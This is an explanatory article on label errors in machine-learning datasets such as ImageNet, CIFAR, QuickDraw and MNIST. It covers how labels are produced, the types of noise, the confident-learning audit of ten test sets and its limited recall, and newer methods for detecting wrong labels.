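# Label quality in academic image benchmarks and in crowd-labelled or behaviour-inferred datasets

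## Where image labels come from and how they go wrong

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or suspension bridge. The programs that do it, now almost always neural networks, learn from examples. Each example is an image with a label naming the class it should show. Researchers split the examples into a training set, used to adjust the network's internal parameters, and a test set, held back from training. The network's accuracy is the share of test images for which its prediction matches the label. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a typical split of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images per class.

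This procedure does not check the labels. People or software produced them, and some are wrong. Researchers use the term label noise for labels that differ from the one a careful, informed judge would give. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) puts the reported share of corrupted labels in real-world datasets at 8.0% to 38.5%. In the cleanest benchmarks, under 1% of labels are wrong. Much of this variation comes from how the labels were produced.

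### How images get their labels

Sometimes the label exists before the image does. When a form asks someone to write a 7 in a particular box, the resulting image already has its label. MNIST, the classic collection of handwritten digits, began with forms of this kind. These labels go wrong when the writer puts something else in the box, or when a clerk or a script introduces an encoding error into the record afterwards. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) cites estimates of around five percent encoding errors in real-world databases.

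CIFAR-10's labellers worked from an instruction sheet, under which wrongly including an image was a worse mistake than wrongly excluding one. They had to reject any picture with two equally prominent objects. Curated labels are labels that people assign under instructions to reject doubtful images, and that somebody then checks. They tend to be accurate, partly because the labellers have excluded the hard cases.

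Crowd labels come from paid online workers with little training, and each label may be one worker's answer or the result of a vote. The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, whose builders hired workers through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that several workers judge each image independently, and the image enters the class only if a convincing majority agrees. The number of votes needed depends on the class. A good consensus might take five people for a Burmese cat but far fewer for a cat. Voting corrects many careless individual errors but not mistakes that most workers share, a limit that Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) stress in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, their account of relabelling ImageNet.

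Copying the label from nearby text is cheaper still. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, describe how this was done for Clothing1M, a set of about a million pictures from shopping websites. If the text around a picture contained exactly one of 14 class names, such as "hoodie" or "shawl", that name became the label; otherwise the builders discarded the picture. An estimated 38.5% of the labels are wrong. A search term can also serve as the label, so that every image a search engine returns for "hoodie" is labelled "hoodie".

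Behaviour-inferred labels come from what users do for other reasons, such as clicking, tagging or rating. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) mentions a very large image set that researchers gathered by searching Instagram hashtags. Someone who tags a photo "jaguar" may have photographed a cat, a car or a football shirt, and has no reason to consider which of these a classifier needs.

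Real datasets often mix these routes, so the usual names for them overlap. "Academic" describes who built a dataset and why, while "crowd-labelled" describes where its labels came from, and ImageNet is both. It is also partly a search-term dataset. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the builders queried search engines with the name of a class, and the query alone determined the label. Workers then saw a grid of results for that class and selected the images that contained it. They were never told what the other 999 classes were. Somebody checking pictures of one terrier breed could not know that the list included 23 other terrier breeds, or which differences between them mattered, so workers were unlikely to reject the wrong terrier if the search engine returned one.

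### Kinds of noise

Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can affect training quite differently, depending on which images are mislabelled and which wrong labels they have. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) lists four common types of label noise: symmetric, asymmetric, instance-dependent and open-set.

Under symmetric noise, every image is equally likely to be mislabelled, and every wrong class is equally likely to be chosen. A photograph of a frog is as likely to be mislabelled "truck" as "deer". Human labellers rarely make errors in this pattern. Researchers mostly create symmetric noise themselves, with a random number generator, to test training methods at a known noise rate. Li and Zhu distinguish two ways of doing this. In the first, the replacement label can be any class, including the true one, so a nominal noise rate of 40% over ten classes leaves only 36% of labels wrong,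 because a tenth of the replacements match the true label. The second excludes the true class, so the full 40% of labels are wrong.

Class-conditional noise is label noise whose probability depends only on the true class, not on the individual image. Asymmetric noise is the lopsided form of it, in which some wrong classes are likelier than others. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the example of an ImageNet tiger, which is more likely to end up under "cheetah" than under "CD player". The whole pattern fits into a noise transition matrix T, where T(i, j) is the probability that an image of true class i carries label j. Here is one for three classes, with invented numbers:

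| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Dog | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Fish | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

In the dog row, of every 100 images that really show a dog, 86 are labelled dog, 12 cat and 2 fish. Each row adds up to 1 and the diagonal holds the correct labels, so a class's error rate is 1 minus its diagonal entry. With equally many images per class, the overall noise rate is the average of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.02, or about 8.7%. If half the images showed dogs and a quarter each showed cats and fish, the same matrix would give 10%. A dataset's noise rate therefore depends on its mix of classes as well as on its labellers.

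The columns show the true classes of the images given each label. With equal classes, the images labelled cat consist of 90 parts cat, 12 parts dog and 1 part fish, so about 12.6% of them are not cats, even though only 10% of cats were mislabelled. Symmetric noise at the same overall rate would put 0.913 in every diagonal cell and 0.043 everywhere else, and a fish would be labelled cat four times as often as in the table.

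A matrix of this kind assigns the same label probabilities to every image of a dog. With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label also varies between images of the same class. Labels are almost always right for a dog standing side-on in daylight but often wrong for one curled up in shadow. The 14% error rate for dogs could be an average of 2% on the easier half of the images and 26% on the harder half. In symbols, the probability becomes P(label = j | true class = i, image = x), which a single matrix cannot represent.

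Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, tested whether human labelling errors are class-conditional, meaning that the probability of each wrong label depends only on the image's true class. They paid crowd workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, sorted the images of each true class into five clusters by visual similarity, and counted the labels given in each cluster. If the noise were class-conditional, the label counts for the five clusters of deer, for example, would differ only by chance. They differed clearly, while artificial labels drawn from the same average matrix of label probabilities for each class produced nearly identical counts across clusters. A statistical test rejected class-conditional noise with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. This p-value is probably too small, because the test seems to treat ten reruns on the same images as separate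 observations, but the training results also suggest that the noise is not class-conditional. A standard network trained on the worst of the crowd labels scored 9.0 percentage points lower on the clean test set than one trained on artificial noise with the same matrix. Experiments with class-conditional noise may therefore overestimate how well networks learn from real labels.

Open-set noise consists of images in the dataset that belong to none of its classes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*, illustrate it with a dataset of two classes, jasmine and cat. A cat filed under jasmine is an ordinary error that can be fixed by moving the image, but a zoo map filed under cat belongs in neither class. The transition matrix has no row for the map, which is why methods that try to infer the true class can fail on such images. Search engines return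 many of them. Jiang and colleagues collected wrongly labelled images from the web and found that they often came from outside the class list and looked more like the class they were filed under than randomly mislabelled images do. The errors also varied from image to image, so web noise can be both open-set and instance-dependent.

### Wrong, incomplete or undecidable

The images discussed so far each had one true class or none. Many photographs have several true classes, and for some nobody can tell which class is correct. An error count is hard to interpret if it combines these cases with plain mistakes.

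Volkov and colleagues use images from ImageNet to show the difference between a wrong label and one of several correct labels. One photograph is wrongly labelled "pier" and shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another is labelled "computer mouse" and does show one, but seven other labels would also be correct, including "keyboard", "desk", "mobile phone" and "T-shirt". A multi-label image is one for which more than one of the dataset's classes is correct. No reasonable person would count "desk" as a classifier's mistake on the second photograph. Wei and colleagues met the same problem in CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The official label for a man holding up a flatfish is usually "flatfish", but crowd workers tend to choose "man", and it is questionable to count their answer as noise.

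The number of multi-label images found in a dataset depends on how thoroughly annotators search each image. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to mark every object, but stopped because whether objects a few dozen pixels wide were marked depended on each annotator's persistence. In their published labels, 33.3% of ImageNet's validation images (the 50,000 that researchers commonly use as its test set) have multiple classes. Earlier relabellings found between 11.0% and 21.6%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to the exhaustive marking they began with.

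*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes two reasons an image may be undecidable. In cases of "ambiguity", the instructions do not settle the answer, and clearer instructions can help. In cases of "impossibility", the image holds too little information, so rewording the instructions cannot help. Experts can decide some images that laypeople cannot. Volkov and colleagues had a photograph of a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper", which laypeople could not distinguish from a sidewinder, an American species. They settled the question by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

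When classes have no sharp boundary between them, even one person may label the same image differently at different times. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the reference annotator graded camera frames by how much cloud hid the view, then graded 232 of them again three months later. On the second pass, 54% of the exact labels changed. Most changes were small: among the 161 frames that received a visibility grade both times, 94% stayed within one grade. Still, an error rate measured against either pass would largely reflect where the annotator happened to draw the boundary that month. Asking more people does not necessarily help. On frames that the reference annotator had called "cloudy", 59% of the crowd's votes were for "obscured" and only 21% for "cloudy". Harvey and colleagues warn against treating that kind of agreement as proof of correctness, because people can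 misread the task in the same way.

Reported error counts depend heavily on these distinctions. Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning, a method that flags probably wrong labels from a model's out-of-sample probabilities, and showed each flagged ImageNet image to five crowd workers. They counted an error when fewer than three workers confirmed the original label, which gave 2,916 errors among the 50,000 validation images. A majority agreed that the method's suggested label was right and the original wrong for only 1,428 of these. A majority saw both classes in 597 images and neither class in 293, and there was no majority for the remaining 598.

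Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, scored the same validation labels against two relabellings that did not depend on this flagging. In ReImageNet, by Volkov and colleagues, trained annotators drew boxes around objects. In ReaL, from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), crowd raters accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed.

| What counts as a wrong ImageNet label | Share of validation images |
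|---|---|
| Flagged, and a majority prefers the suggested label (Northcutt and colleagues) | 2.9% |
| Flagged, and fewer than three of five workers confirm the label (Northcutt and colleagues) | 5.8% |
| Class not among the objects boxed in ReImageNet (Guo) | 11.1% |
| Class rejected under ReaL (Guo) | 15.7% |
| Wrong by ReImageNet, or correct but with several labelled objects (sum of Guo's figures) | about 41% |

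The last row uses a deliberately strict definition, under which a label counts as wrong unless it is the only right one. Guo counts images with several right labels as correct if the original label is one of them. That seems more sensible, though a benchmark that accepts one answer per image will still penalise models for giving another right answer. The two middle rates also hide disagreement about which images are mislabelled. Guo reports that ReImageNet and ReaL agree on whether the original label is correct for 86% of images. Together with the rates of 11.1% and 15.7%, this implies that the label is wrong according to both on only about 6% of images, and according to at least one on about 20%. Error rates are therefore not much use for comparing datasets unless their definitions are given.

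### Noise in training and noise in testing

A wrong label has different effects in the training set and the test set. In the training set, it affects what the network learns. Song and colleagues point to experiments in which networks fitted an entire training set with any proportion of corrupted labels, then did poorly on new images. The damage is usually smaller than the noise rate might suggest, because many errors are inconsistent with one another and the correct labels outweigh them. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a standard network reached 92.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images after training on the original labels, and 77.69% after training on the worst crowd labels, of which 40.21% were wrong.

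Wrong labels in the test set distort the score, though they don't affect what the network learns. If 6% of test images are mislabelled, a classifier that is always right will score 94%. Wrong labels also distort measured calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, because a prediction counts as right only if it matches the label. Studies of training noise therefore need a clean test set, but they do not always have one. Northcutt and colleagues note that researchers who train on WebVision, a large collection of web images, often report accuracy on ImageNet's validation set as if its labels were clean.

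The problem is worse when the same process labelled both the training and test sets, because a network can learn that process's habits and score higher by reproducing them. Tsipras and colleagues found 2,156 multi-object images in a sample of 10,000 from ImageNet's validation set. For 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the label. The networks still predicted the official label much more often than a random choice among the objects would. For example, people tend to see a military uniform in a picture of a soldier in a spiked helmet, but the label is "pickelhaube", the name of the helmet, and the networks predict "pickelhaube". They had presumably learned from the training labels that ImageNet classifies such pictures by the helmet, and the test labels counted that prediction as correct.

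## An audit of ten test sets with one method

Northcutt and colleagues counted ImageNet's label errors as part of a 2021 audit that applied one procedure to ten popular datasets: six of images, three of text and one of sound. They also asked whether wrong test labels could change which of two models looks better. People had assigned or checked the labels in some of the datasets, while in others the labels came from players of a drawing game or from customers rating a purchase. Two of the datasets together hold about 60 million items, too many to check by hand, so crowd workers judged only labels that confident learning had flagged.

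### Confident learning, step by step

The method comes from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). It needs the given labels and, for every item, a classifier's probability for each class. These probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning that the classifier has not trained on that item. A network trained on a mislabelled picture may have memorised the wrong label, and its probabilities would then support that label. To avoid this, the auditor uses cross-validation, which involves splitting the data into, for example, four parts, training a network on three of them, predicting the fourth, and repeating until every part has been predicted. For most of the ten datasets, Northcutt and colleagues first trained a network on the training set and then fine-tuned it on the test set using cross-validation.

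The next step sets a threshold for each class. The threshold t_j is the average probability of class j over all items labelled j:

t_j = (1 / n_j) × Σ p(j; x), summed over the n_j items x labelled j

An item counts as a probable member of class j if its probability for j reaches t_j. An item that reaches several thresholds is assigned to the most probable of those classes, and an item that reaches none is not counted. The method uses a separate threshold for each class, rather than simply taking the most probable class, because networks tend to be overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others. A probability of 0.6 can then be strong evidence for a class that usually gets low probabilities and weak evidence for one that usually gets high probabilities.

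The counts go into a table with a row for each given label and a column for each probable true class. Scaling each row to add up to the number of items with that label, then dividing every cell by the size of the dataset, gives the estimated joint distribution of given and true labels. Each cell estimates the share of the dataset with that pair of labels. All the cells together therefore add up to 1, whereas in a noise transition matrix each row adds up to 1. The cells off the diagonal add up to the estimated share of wrong labels. If that share is 3% of 10,000 items, the method flags 300. The audit chose the items with the lowest margins, where the margin is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class.

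Here are ten pictures with invented probabilities:

| Picture | Given label | P(cat) | P(dog) | Probable class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat | 0.80 |
| 2 | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat | 0.80 |
| 3 | cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat | 0.60 |
| 4 | cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat | 0.60 |
| 5 | cat | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog | −0.80 |
| 6 | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog | 0.80 |
| 7 | dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | dog | 0.60 |
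| 8 | dog | 0.35 | 0.65 | dog | 0.30 |
| 9 | dog | 0.55 | 0.45 | none | −0.10 |
| 10 | dog | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat | −0.60 |

The threshold for cat is the average of 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.10, which is 0.70. The same calculation for dog gives 0.60. Picture 5 has a cat label but reaches the dog threshold, picture 10 has a dog label but reaches the cat threshold, and picture 9 reaches neither. The cat row therefore holds 4 cats and 1 dog, and the dog row 1 cat and 3 dogs. Since five pictures have the label dog, the dog row scales up to 1.25 and 3.75. Dividing by ten gives the joint distribution:

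| Given label | Truly cat | Truly dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Dog | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The estimated share of wrong labels is 0.100 + 0.125, or 22.5%. That is 2.25 pictures in ten, so the method flags the two with the lowest margins, pictures 5 and 10. A cruder rule that flags every disagreement between network and label would also flag picture 9, where the network gives cat only a slightly higher probability than the labelled class.

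In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others under three conditions. The noise has to be class-conditional, each label has to be more likely on members of its own class than on members of any other, and the network's errors must not push a predicted probability across its threshold. In their example, a dog is mislabelled "fox". If the ideal probability of dog is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, the network can understate that probability by almost 0.1 before the method misses the error. An auditor cannot verify these conditions without knowing the true labels, which is one reason to have people check the labels it flags.

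### Five workers per flagged label

The 2021 audit checked every dataset the same way it checked ImageNet. Five crowd workers judged each flagged item, and the given label counted as an error if fewer than three of them voted for it. Each worker saw the item beside clear examples of two classes, the given one and the one the algorithm suggested, and answered that it belonged to the first, the second, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues allowed about five seconds per image and spent $1,623.29 on the whole check. A vote for "both" evidently did not count as a vote for the given label, because pictures with two correct labels appear among the errors.

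The errors fall into the four categories already counted for ImageNet. An error is "correctable" if a majority of reviewers chose the suggested class, as with a crab labelled "lobster" in CIFAR-100. It is "multi-label" if both classes apply, as with a hamster in a cup. "Neither" covers items that fit neither class, such as a drawing labelled "pineapple", with "raccoon" suggested, that shows neither one. "Non-agreement" covers errors on which no majority agreed, including an object that could be a yo-yo or a frisbee.

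The workers' corrections could only be as accurate as the two labels they were shown. One ImageNet picture was labelled "tick", and the workers accepted the suggested label "scorpion", but the animal is a camel spider.

The table lists the results from the lowest error rate to the highest. The last column, calculated from the audit's counts, includes only correctable errors.

| Dataset | Origin of the labels | Items | Flagged | Confirmed / checked | Error rate | Correctable only |
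|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits that writers had to copy | 10,000 | 100 | 15 / 100 | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Search term, then labellers | 10,000 | 275 | 54 / 275 | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | Forum where the message appeared | 7,532 | 93 | 82 / 93 | 1.09% | 0.29% |
| AudioSet (sound) | Majority of three raters | 20,371 | 307 | 275 / 307 | 1.35% | not sorted |
| Caltech-256 | Search term, then four labellers | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 / 2,360 | 1.54% | 0.74% |
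| IMDB (text) | Film reviewer's own score | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 / 1,310 | 2.90% | 0.69% |
| Amazon Reviews (text) | Customer's star rating | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 732 / 1,000 | 3.90% | 1.61% |
| ImageNet | Search term, then crowd votes | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 / 5,440 | 5.83% | 2.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | Search term, then labellers | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 / 2,235 | 5.85% | 3.18% |
| QuickDraw | Word that a player had to draw | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 1,870 / 2,500 | 10.12% | 5.67% |

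The average error rate across the ten test sets, weighted equally, is 3.3%. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked a random sample of the flagged items, and Northcutt and colleagues scaled up the result. In QuickDraw, for example, 74.8% of the sample were errors, which implies about 5.1 million errors among the 6.8 million flagged drawings. Both samples were large enough to keep the sampling error at around 0.2 percentage points.

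Northcutt and colleagues conclude that carefully curated datasets generally have fewer label errors than automatically collected ones. Curation is only part of the explanation, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were labelled by the same procedure, yet CIFAR-100 has about eleven times the error rate. It has ten times as many classes, and some of them, such as lobster and crab, are easy to confuse.

### Labels from a drawing game and from star ratings

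QuickDraw consists of doodles from an online game that gave each player a word to draw and used that word as the drawing's label. According to the dataset's description, drawings may be incomplete or may not match the label. The label correctly records what the player was supposed to draw, so an error here means that the drawing doesn't show it, as with one labelled "tiger" that shows an eye.

MNIST's labels also existed before its images, yet its error rate is the lowest in the table, while QuickDraw's is the highest, at 67 times that rate. A digit is much easier to draw than a tiger, and someone filling in a form probably takes more care than someone playing a game. Difficulty and care seem to matter more than whether the label came first.

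In Amazon Reviews, each item is the text of a customer's review and the label is the number of stars that customer gave. Northcutt and colleagues removed two-star and four-star reviews because these are hard to distinguish from one-star and five-star reviews and could inflate the error count. The 3.90% therefore applies to an easier version of the task. A label counts as an error here if it misdescribes the text, even if the customer gave the rating they intended. For example, a customer may write a glowing review but give one star because the parcel came late. In 430 of the 732 confirmed cases, no majority of workers preferred the suggested rating, so many of these may be mixed reviews for which no rating is clearly right.

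These results do not show that behaviour-inferred labels are generally worse than human-assigned ones. The star ratings and IMDB's film scores both have lower measured error rates than ImageNet's crowd labels. The users who gave these ratings knew their own opinion of the film or product, and the label roughly records that opinion. QuickDraw's players had less reason to draw the object named in the label. The comparison also mixes text with images, and three rating classes with a thousand object classes, so it cannot separate the effect of the labels' origin from the effect of the task.

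### How many errors the method misses

Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong labels that the method flags. The audit measured precision, which averaged 51% over the ten datasets but ranged from 15% for MNIST to 90% for AudioSet. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) points out that when wrong labels are rare, relatively few false alarms can outnumber the correct detections, which partly explains the low values. The false alarms in the audit included a sewing machine cropped to a small part and an aeroplane photographed from inside the cockpit. Workers removed the false alarms from the count, so low precision made the audit more expensive but had little effect on the published error rates.

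Recall matters more, and the main study did not measure it, because nobody looked at the unflagged items. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, give an identity that shows the consequence:

share flagged = true error rate × recall / precision

Multiplying both sides by precision gives the share of labels that are flagged and really wrong, which is what the audit published:

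published rate = true error rate × recall

Recall cannot exceed 1, so the published rate is a lower bound, at least for the audit's broad definition of an error. If the method finds half of the wrong labels, the true rate is twice the published one. This seems about right for ImageNet, where Volkov and colleagues found about 12% of the original labels incorrect, against the audit's 5.83%. Northcutt and colleagues' own experts reviewed a sample of unflagged images and estimated a rate near 20%.

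The recall of confident learning can be far below 50%. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested the method on 400,000 scanned pages from litigation against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every label, and the project lead reviewed each one they rejected or doubted. In the test set of 40,000 pages, 11.8% of labels were wrong or remained doubtful. Confident learning, run with eleven different classifiers, flagged between 2.0% and 6.0%. Its precision was 40% to 57%, similar to the average in the 2021 audit, but its recall was only 10.5% to 22.8%. If crowd workers had then removed the false flags, the published error rate would have been between 1.2% and 2.7%.

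The method did badly because the errors were consistent. The original release had no written definitions of the categories, and 84% of the "letters" that the reviewers moved to another category were memos. A network trained on such labels learns to classify these memos as letters and then gives the wrong label a high probability. More accurate networks do not solve this. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven networks, caught the smallest share of the errors. RVL-CDIP is an unfavourable case because many of its wrongly labelled pages fit none of the 16 categories, but the method also caught only 11% to 26% of the errors for which the reviewers had found a correct category.

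Results are much better when experimenters add the label errors themselves. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) reports tests of cleanlab, the standard software for confident learning, with 5% to 40% of labels wrong. Recall was 90% to 94% on CIFAR-10 and 83% to 86% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Artificial errors typically conflict with the correct labels of similar images, so a network is unlikely to learn them. Errors that remain in a published benchmark are more likely to be ones that many labellers make in the same way, so recall on artificial errors is probably a poor guide to recall on these.

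Confident learning assumes class-conditional noise, which Wei and colleagues' crowd labels contradict. When this assumption is false, the method can miss errors for a similar reason. If the mislabelled dogs are mostly small and fluffy, a network can learn to call such dogs cats, and confident learning will miss them.

This limits how reliably the ten rates can rank the datasets. In RVL-CDIP, recall varied about twofold with the choice of classifier, and from 5% to 40% between categories. The 2021 audit used a small two-layer network for MNIST, larger ones for the other image sets and simple word-based models for text, so recall probably differed between datasets too. The near-tie between ImageNet and CIFAR-100 is therefore weak evidence about which is cleaner, and even the order of Amazon Reviews and ImageNet could be an artefact. The gap between MNIST and QuickDraw is more reliable, because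 for MNIST to have a true error rate of 10%, the method would have had to find only 15 of 1,000 wrong labels.

### Newer ways of finding suspect labels

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 change how suspected label errors are found. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* keeps confident learning but alters the loss function, the formula that penalises a network's mistakes during training. This raised recall significantly but lowered precision.

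In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) asked whether out-of-sample probabilities are necessary. The alternative is to record a network's probabilities while it trains on the suspect items themselves, since networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. To compare methods fairly, they had each method flag as many items as the dataset had wrong labels, then measured the share of errors it missed. No method was best in every case, but the most reliable one averaged the probabilities over all of training and then compared the given label with the most probable other label. For most methods other than confident learning, training on all the data worked better than cross-validation, and it needs only one training run.

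Li and colleagues designed their label-swap audit for cases where the auditor gets only a finished network that has already memorised its wrong labels. The audit uses gradients, which describe how training on one item would change each of the network's parameters. Memorising a label makes these changes smaller but leaves their relative pattern largely intact. A cat labelled "dog" has a pattern unlike that of ordinary dogs, and recomputing the gradient with the label "cat" gives a pattern like that of ordinary cats. The audit flags an item if the nearest other label fits better than the given one.

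Li and colleagues compared the two methods in 11 settings with known wrong labels, some artificial and some from crowd workers. The label-swap audit flagged 74 items for every 100 wrong labels, with a precision of 0.94. Confident learning flagged 93 for every 100, with a precision of 0.85, but took about 23 minutes, compared with 14 seconds for the label-swap audit. The label-swap audit also misses more errors between similar classes. On crowd labels for CIFAR-100, it found 54% of the errors between unrelated groups of classes but only 28% of those within a group.

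Another approach is to look for items that many models get wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and found 1,892 that all of them misclassified. By the ReImageNet labels, 61% of these images were mislabelled, but those errors made up only about a fifth of all the wrong labels in the set. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses just two models and checks the items that both get wrong.

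Models can also replace the crowd workers. *AutoVDC* (2025) uses vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, to clean image datasets automatically. Guo tested how well two such models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, detect wrong labels, counting an image as mislabelled only if both flagged it. On ImageNet pictures that classifiers had failed on, the two models together had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.68. On randomly chosen pictures, precision fell to 0.68 and recall to 0.47. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because an earlier network misclassified them, the two models found one of about 14 errors that a human annotator had found.

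## MNIST, digits collected on forms

MNIST, which had the lowest error rate in the 2021 audit, consists of small greyscale pictures of single digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The digits come from forms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected around 1990, when the Census Bureau wanted to know how well machines could read handwritten census returns. Each form had printed strings of characters for the writer to copy into boxes, but that alone did not make the labels accurate. NIST (1995) describes the labels in its full collection of over 800,000 characters as hand-checked, and the checking probably explains more of MNIST's low error rate than the copying does.

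### From a form to a labelled digit

Census Bureau field workers and high school students filled in the forms. Of the bureau's 3,400 permanent field workers, 2,100 returned theirs, according to *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992). The students completed another 500 as a short exercise during class. NIST labelled the two sets differently, as *Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training* (Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, 1992) explains.

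For the Census workers' forms, a program cut the writing in each box into single characters and matched them, in order, to the printed string. If the string was 70381, the third piece got the label 3. When the program split one digit in two or left two digits joined, the later pieces got their neighbours' labels. The program cut 11.2% of characters incorrectly. One laboratory worker therefore looked at each image separately, next to its proposed label, and kept the label, changed it or threw the image out. Checking more than 300,000 characters took about six months.

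NIST did not have time to repeat this for the students' forms. By then it had a character recogniser that was right about 90% of the time, which supplied the initial labels. People then corrected them in two alternating passes. In the checking pass, a screen showed up to 1,024 images with the same label, for example 4, and the checker marked any that were not 4s. In the correcting pass, someone viewed each marked image on its own and either gave it a new label, which went back for checking, or rejected it as unreadable. Some images could have gone back and forth indefinitely because different people did the checking and the correcting. A final pass removed any image whose label the checker still did not accept, so some of the most disputed digits never entered the dataset.

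Northcutt and colleagues write that MNIST's labels came from matching the digits to the copying instructions. That was only the first step for the Census workers' digits. The students' labels instead record how a machine and several people read each digit, which protects against miscopying. Wilkinson and colleagues report that writers swapped characters and that some wrote wrong or ambiguous ones on purpose. A student who wrote a clear 1 where the form asked for a 7 should have ended up with the label 1, whereas in the drawing game QuickDraw the label would have stayed 7.

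### Digits that people read differently

Checking by eye cannot settle every case. Wilkinson and colleagues show that four ambiguous shapes can represent all ten digits: one could be a 1 or a 7, one a 3 or a 5, one a 4 or a 9, and one a 0, 2, 6 or 8. The checking screen also influenced the checkers, since someone looking at a thousand 4s may accept a doubtful one that they would have called a 9 if they had seen it alone. NIST did not measure how often this happened. Wilkinson and colleagues did not want to remove all ambiguous digits, because people write them on real forms too.

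One experiment from the conference gives a rough upper limit on the number of bad labels. A person read 10,000 of the students' digits at about two per second, without seeing the labels, and disagreed with the label on 1.57% of them. Some of these 157 disagreements must have been the reader's mistakes, so a careful reader would probably have disagreed with fewer labels. The best machine at the conference had almost the same error rate, 1.56%.

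### Mixing the two groups

NIST originally provided the Census workers' digits for training and the students' digits for testing. Grother (1993), in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, measured the effect of this split. A classifier trained on Census digits misread 1.7% of other Census workers' digits but 6.8% of the students'. When he trained it on students' digits instead, the error rates were 3.5% and 3.8%. The students' writing was more varied and included many more sevens with a crossbar. The Census workers who chose to return the form were probably also more careful than average. The program that cut up the forms failed more often on theirs, so it may have lost some of their hardest digits.

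Christopher Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun created MNIST (the M stands for "modified") so that the training and test digits would come from similar writers. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) describes their method. The creators put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set, then added Census digits until each set had 60,000 images. Finally they cut the test set to 10,000, possibly because computers of the time were slow, and the other 50,000 test digits were lost for about 25 years.

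### Fifteen doubtful labels and nine errors

Crowd workers confirmed 85 of the 100 test labels flagged in the audit. For the other 15, a majority chose the suggested digit in 10 cases and neither digit in 3, and there was no majority in 2. One of the 85 false alarms is probably a badly drawn 5.

Keysers (2006), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, describes a test digit that is labelled 9 but looks like a 4. Four of the best classifiers of the time all got it "wrong". Keysers suggests that one might prefer a classifier that answers 4, even though answering 9 would score higher. He argues that some pairs of digits cannot be told apart from the image alone, so no classifier can be expected to get them all right.

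The best classifiers now make about as many errors as there are doubtful labels. *Computational Eco-Systems for Handwritten Digits Recognition* (2017) reports 17 errors (0.17%) and presents this as the first result to beat humans, whose error rate is supposedly about 0.2%. That human figure is weak because, as Keysers points out, nobody had measured it on the whole test set. *MNIST-NET10* (2020) lists a combination of networks that averaged 13 errors. *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports 9.

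If the crowd workers were right about the 13 labels that a majority rejected, a perfect reader of digits would disagree with all 13 and have an error rate of at least 0.13%. A classifier with 9 errors must have matched at least 4 of the rejected labels. It might have used some detail of the stroke that the workers missed in their few seconds per image, or learned from the training set how NIST's checkers tended to label such shapes.

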